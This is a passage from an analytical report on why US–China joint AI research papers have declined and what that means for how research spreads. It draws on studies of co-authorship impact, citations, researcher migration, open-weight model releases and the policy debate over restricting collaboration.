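Chinese policy has also changed. Flynn and colleagues note that in March 2020 the government stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals, which could reduce joint papers regardless of US policy. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in US foreign policy, says political controls and strict data rules make foreign researchers hesitant to commit to work in China. These pressures also apply to Europeans, so they cannot easily explain why China's research ties with the US weakened more than those with Europe.

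On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The proposal came too late to have caused the slowdown, but it could make some joint projects harder. The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, so it would not restrict a joint paper once it is published. The exemption would not cover unpublished work on a listed technology that a Chinese researcher sends to an American co-author.

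## What fewer joint papers mean for the spread of AI research

AI research spreads between the United States and China when people write papers together, read and cite each other's published work, take jobs in the other country, or use each other's released models and code. A count of joint papers measures only the first of these. How much a fall in that count matters depends on what co-authors share that does not spread in other ways.

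A published paper explains a method and reports results, mostly the ones that worked. A co-author also learns what failed, how the team cleaned its data and which settings kept a training run stable. Little of this gets written down, and people mostly learn it by working with someone who knows it. A co-author also sees results months before outsiders do, and may be able to use data that the other team cannot publish, such as hospital scans.

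Chinese researchers caught up with American ones in their choice of topics without much need for joint papers. In *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared papers written entirely in China with papers written entirely in the US, and measured how far Chinese research topics trailed American ones. The lag disappeared in 2018, before joint papers stalled. Min and colleagues credit open access to algorithms and papers, researchers abroad and those who returned, and weakly protected data. But researchers who wrote all-Chinese papers may have learned from American co-authors on other projects, and China still lagged on measures of quality.

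### Whether joint papers have more impact

In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024) tested whether co-authorship between the two countries adds to a paper's impact, using data on about 5.4 million AI papers and 363,000 AI scientists from 2000 to 2021. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, usually the head of the laboratory, and measured its impact by citations in its first two years. They then matched joint papers with papers from the same lead country that had the same publication year, team size and last-author affiliation, but no co-author from the other country.

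Chinese-led papers with American co-authors had more impact than matched papers without them throughout the period. For American-led papers, a Chinese co-author made no difference in the first decade but brought significantly more citations in the last five years, so the paper's abstract overstates the result in saying that both countries "always" had more impact together. The advantage of collaborating was larger in AI than in seven other areas of computer science.

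Part of the advantage could arise because scientists with good reputations find foreign partners more easily and would probably have written well-cited papers without them. Matching papers by affiliation does little to correct for this, because the same university employs stronger and weaker researchers. AlShebli and colleagues therefore also compared papers with the same last author, and the advantage remained, especially in recent years. This is a much better test, but a laboratory head may still put the best students or the most promising ideas into joint projects.

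Joint papers may also get more citations because people in both countries know the authors. To check for favouritism, AlShebli and colleagues excluded citations from the lead author's own country. But for an American-led paper, this still counts citations from China, where the Chinese co-author's colleagues are most likely to have heard of it. Some of the extra citations could therefore reflect a wider audience rather than better research. That would still be diffusion, since more people in the partner country would be using the work. Joint papers were also accepted at higher rates by five leading AI conferences, which a wider audience cannot easily explain because reviewers there do not see the authors' names.

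The United States may have more to lose than China from a decline in joint papers. US papers with China had more impact than US papers with any other major partner, but China's papers with India, South Korea, Australia, the UK and Canada had more impact than its papers with the US. AlShebli and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, and the differences may partly reflect who chooses to collaborate rather than the collaboration itself.

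### Citations and Chinese independence

Joint papers are more common in influential research than in AI research as a whole. *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research* (CSET, 2022) examines the most-cited 5% of AI papers. In 2019, the two countries had about the same number of these papers, and 24% of each country's total were joint. CSET put their combined share of the world's highly cited AI papers at about 65%, so joint papers made up roughly 9% of the worldwide total, compared with only 2% to 3% of all AI papers in 2021.

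CSET's later *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* used a looser cut-off for highly cited papers, the top 10%. In 2021, 28% of American and about 17% of Chinese highly cited AI papers were joint. The shares differ because China by then had about 1.6 times as many highly cited papers as the US. Much of China's gain came from papers without foreign partners. If the number of highly cited joint papers fell by 20%, the US would lose 5.6% of its highly cited papers and China 3.4%. These estimates are probably too high, since the researchers would presumably have written some of those papers separately.

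Researchers can read foreign work without collaborating on it, and foreign researchers use Chinese work. CSET's 2022 brief found that highly cited Chinese papers received 35% of their citations from outside China, and that the number of foreign citations had risen steadily. Citations between China and the US also increased, but by 2021 they had fallen further below the level Gallo and colleagues would expect from each country's total citations. This might suggest that reading has not made up for the relative decline in joint work. However, a joint paper that cites American research presumably also counts as a Chinese paper citing American research, so a shortage of joint papers would itself reduce citations between the two countries.

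Research can also spread through third countries. Gallo and colleagues found that France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel were building closer research ties with both the US and China. A method developed at Stanford could reach Beijing through a group in Toronto that works with both, without any joint US–China paper.

Patents give another measure of how fast knowledge spreads. Stanford HAI reported in 2026 that most AI patents receive their first citation from a later patent within two to three years. After ten years, 19% of US patents still had no citations, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. US filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less. Inventors in the US therefore appear to draw on Chinese inventions more than Chinese inventors draw on American ones, although citation habits differ between countries. None of these figures separates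 inventions that grew out of joint research from other inventions, so they cannot show whether fewer joint papers slow the spread of knowledge.

Chinese inventors also rely less on American science than they used to. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, linked Chinese patents in all fields to the research behind them. China's own share of that research rose from 1% in 2000 to 26% in 2025 and passed the American share in 2021. They conclude that restricting China's access to American science no longer fits the actual US position. But 74% of the research behind Chinese patents in 2025 came from outside China, so Chinese inventors still depend heavily on foreign science.

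### Researchers who move

People who change countries take their know-how with them, and many keep working with their former colleagues. AlShebli and colleagues tracked moves by changes in the affiliations listed on scientists' papers. They found that the US was the largest source of AI scientists moving to China, and China was the largest source of those moving to the US. Judging by their names, at least 96% of the scientists moving in each direction had Asian ancestry.

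After scientists moved from the US to China, 54% of their papers had a US-based co-author, compared with 3% for similar scientists in China who had not made the move. For those who went from China to the US, 42% of papers had a co-author in China, compared with 1.5% for similar scientists in the US. Some of these papers must have been under way before the move, but ten years later the share was still about 36% for those who had gone to China and had risen to 51% for those who had gone to the US. A drop in migration would therefore probably reduce joint papers for many years.

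The study leaves out anyone who had not published before moving, including many students. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a follow-up for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, covers some of them. It starts from a random sample of 175 papers from the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Of the 675 authors, 100 had a first degree from a Chinese university and were working or studying at a US institution. By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had left for Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

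This is good evidence against a mass return to China, at least among researchers who were already established in the US. The sample is small, though, so the true departure rate could be from about 5% to 18%. Sheehan and Zhuang also classified institutions by the location of their headquarters, so a researcher at an American company's laboratory in Beijing would count as having stayed in the US.

A few departures can also matter a lot. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. Many American startups now build on Kimi and other open Chinese models, so in a sense they are using some of what Yang learned in the US.

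There are clearer signs that fewer researchers are moving from China to the United States. Between the 2019 and 2022 NeurIPS conferences, the share of sampled authors at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%. According to the 2022 study, more researchers from China were choosing to stay there, but it gave no percentage.

Stanford HAI reported in 2026 that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US had fallen 89% since 2017. The underlying data, from the company Zeki, cover only talent outside China, so the figure does not measure US–China migration. The number fell 80% in the last year, so a year earlier it was about 45% below its 2017 level. Most of the drop therefore came too late to explain why joint papers stalled around 2019 to 2021.

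### Released models and company research

The most advanced AI research now happens mainly in companies, and much of it never appears in a paper. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models released in 2025, using a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. Companies built 87 of them without academic partners, and academic institutions built only one on their own. Developers did not release the training code, the software that would let others repeat the training, for 80 of the 95. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also did not disclose the size of several leading models or of their training data. The number of joint papers is therefore a poor guide to how frontier research spreads, because it excludes unpublished work.

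Companies can spread some of their work without publishing a full account of it. If a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can run and adapt the model. Most Chinese laboratories release both weights and model code, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Other developers have made more than 100,000 modified versions of the Qwen models from Alibaba, a Chinese technology company. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of model downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and American developers for 15.8%, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

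Releasing model weights allows Chinese work to reach American users without co-authorship, but the weights do not show how developers produced them. At most 15 of the 95 notable models came with training code, and 30 of the 95 were Chinese, so at least half of the Chinese models lacked it. Anyone who wants to train a similar model still has to work out how, or hire someone who knows.

### The dispute over benefits and risks

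Supporters of collaboration argue that it brings talent to the United States and lets Americans see what Chinese researchers are doing. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* says the idea of protecting an American lead by closing off contact is outdated, because China is now a scientific leader too. On this view, blanket restrictions would cut off American access to important research. The Carnegie results support the point about talent, since most researchers in the sample stayed in the United States and now work for American companies and universities.

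Critics worry about what China gains from joint research. Members of the House select committee on China opposed renewing the US–China science agreement because they thought China was gaining too much from it, according to the Quincy Institute's *Rekindling the U.S. China ST Relationship* (2024). Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the New America think tank, said in Axios' *The stakes of a swift U.S.-China decoupling* (2020) that the openness of the American system "has been exploited", but asked whether the US could keep it in a more resilient form. The concern is stronger for AI than for most fields because the same methods can serve civilian, surveillance and military purposes. CSET found that China had a disproportionate share of influential papers in research areas that included surveillance.

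Both arguments depend on co-authors learning things they could not get from a published paper. The more they learn this way, the greater both the benefits and the risks of joint work, so ending it would do little harm but also protect little if they learn little. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends on the project and on which side knows more, and the American advantage in knowledge is much smaller than it was in 2010.

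Michael Sellitto, then deputy director of Stanford HAI, gave the critics a different answer in a 2022 interview with Tech Monitor. He argued that Chinese researchers would get most of the knowledge whether or not Americans worked with them, because academics intend to publish most of their AI research openly and even researchers in industry demand the right to publish.

Open publication still largely spreads university research, except for unwritten know-how and unreleased data. It spreads company research much less reliably than it did in 2022. Stanford HAI found that companies on their own produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers for 2022 but only six for 2024. The 2024 list may change as citations accumulate, but the drop is consistent with companies withholding training code. Researchers can no longer rely on open publication to spread the most advanced work.

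The need to protect secret training methods is a weak argument against joint papers. A company with such a method will not usually let its staff write about it with a Chinese university. The method is more likely to spread when employees change jobs or someone steals it, and a ban on academic co-authorship would prevent neither.

*Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (Wagner and Simon, 2026) proposes sorting joint research by security risk and ruling out only the most dangerous category. This would probably keep most of the benefits of collaboration, though someone would have to judge the risk of AI methods whose uses are hard to predict. The US government is considering a much broader rule against federally funded collaboration with China, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), an article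 in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites the Washington Post. Such a rule would mainly restrict universities, whose research is mostly public already, and would barely affect privately funded work at the leading AI companies.
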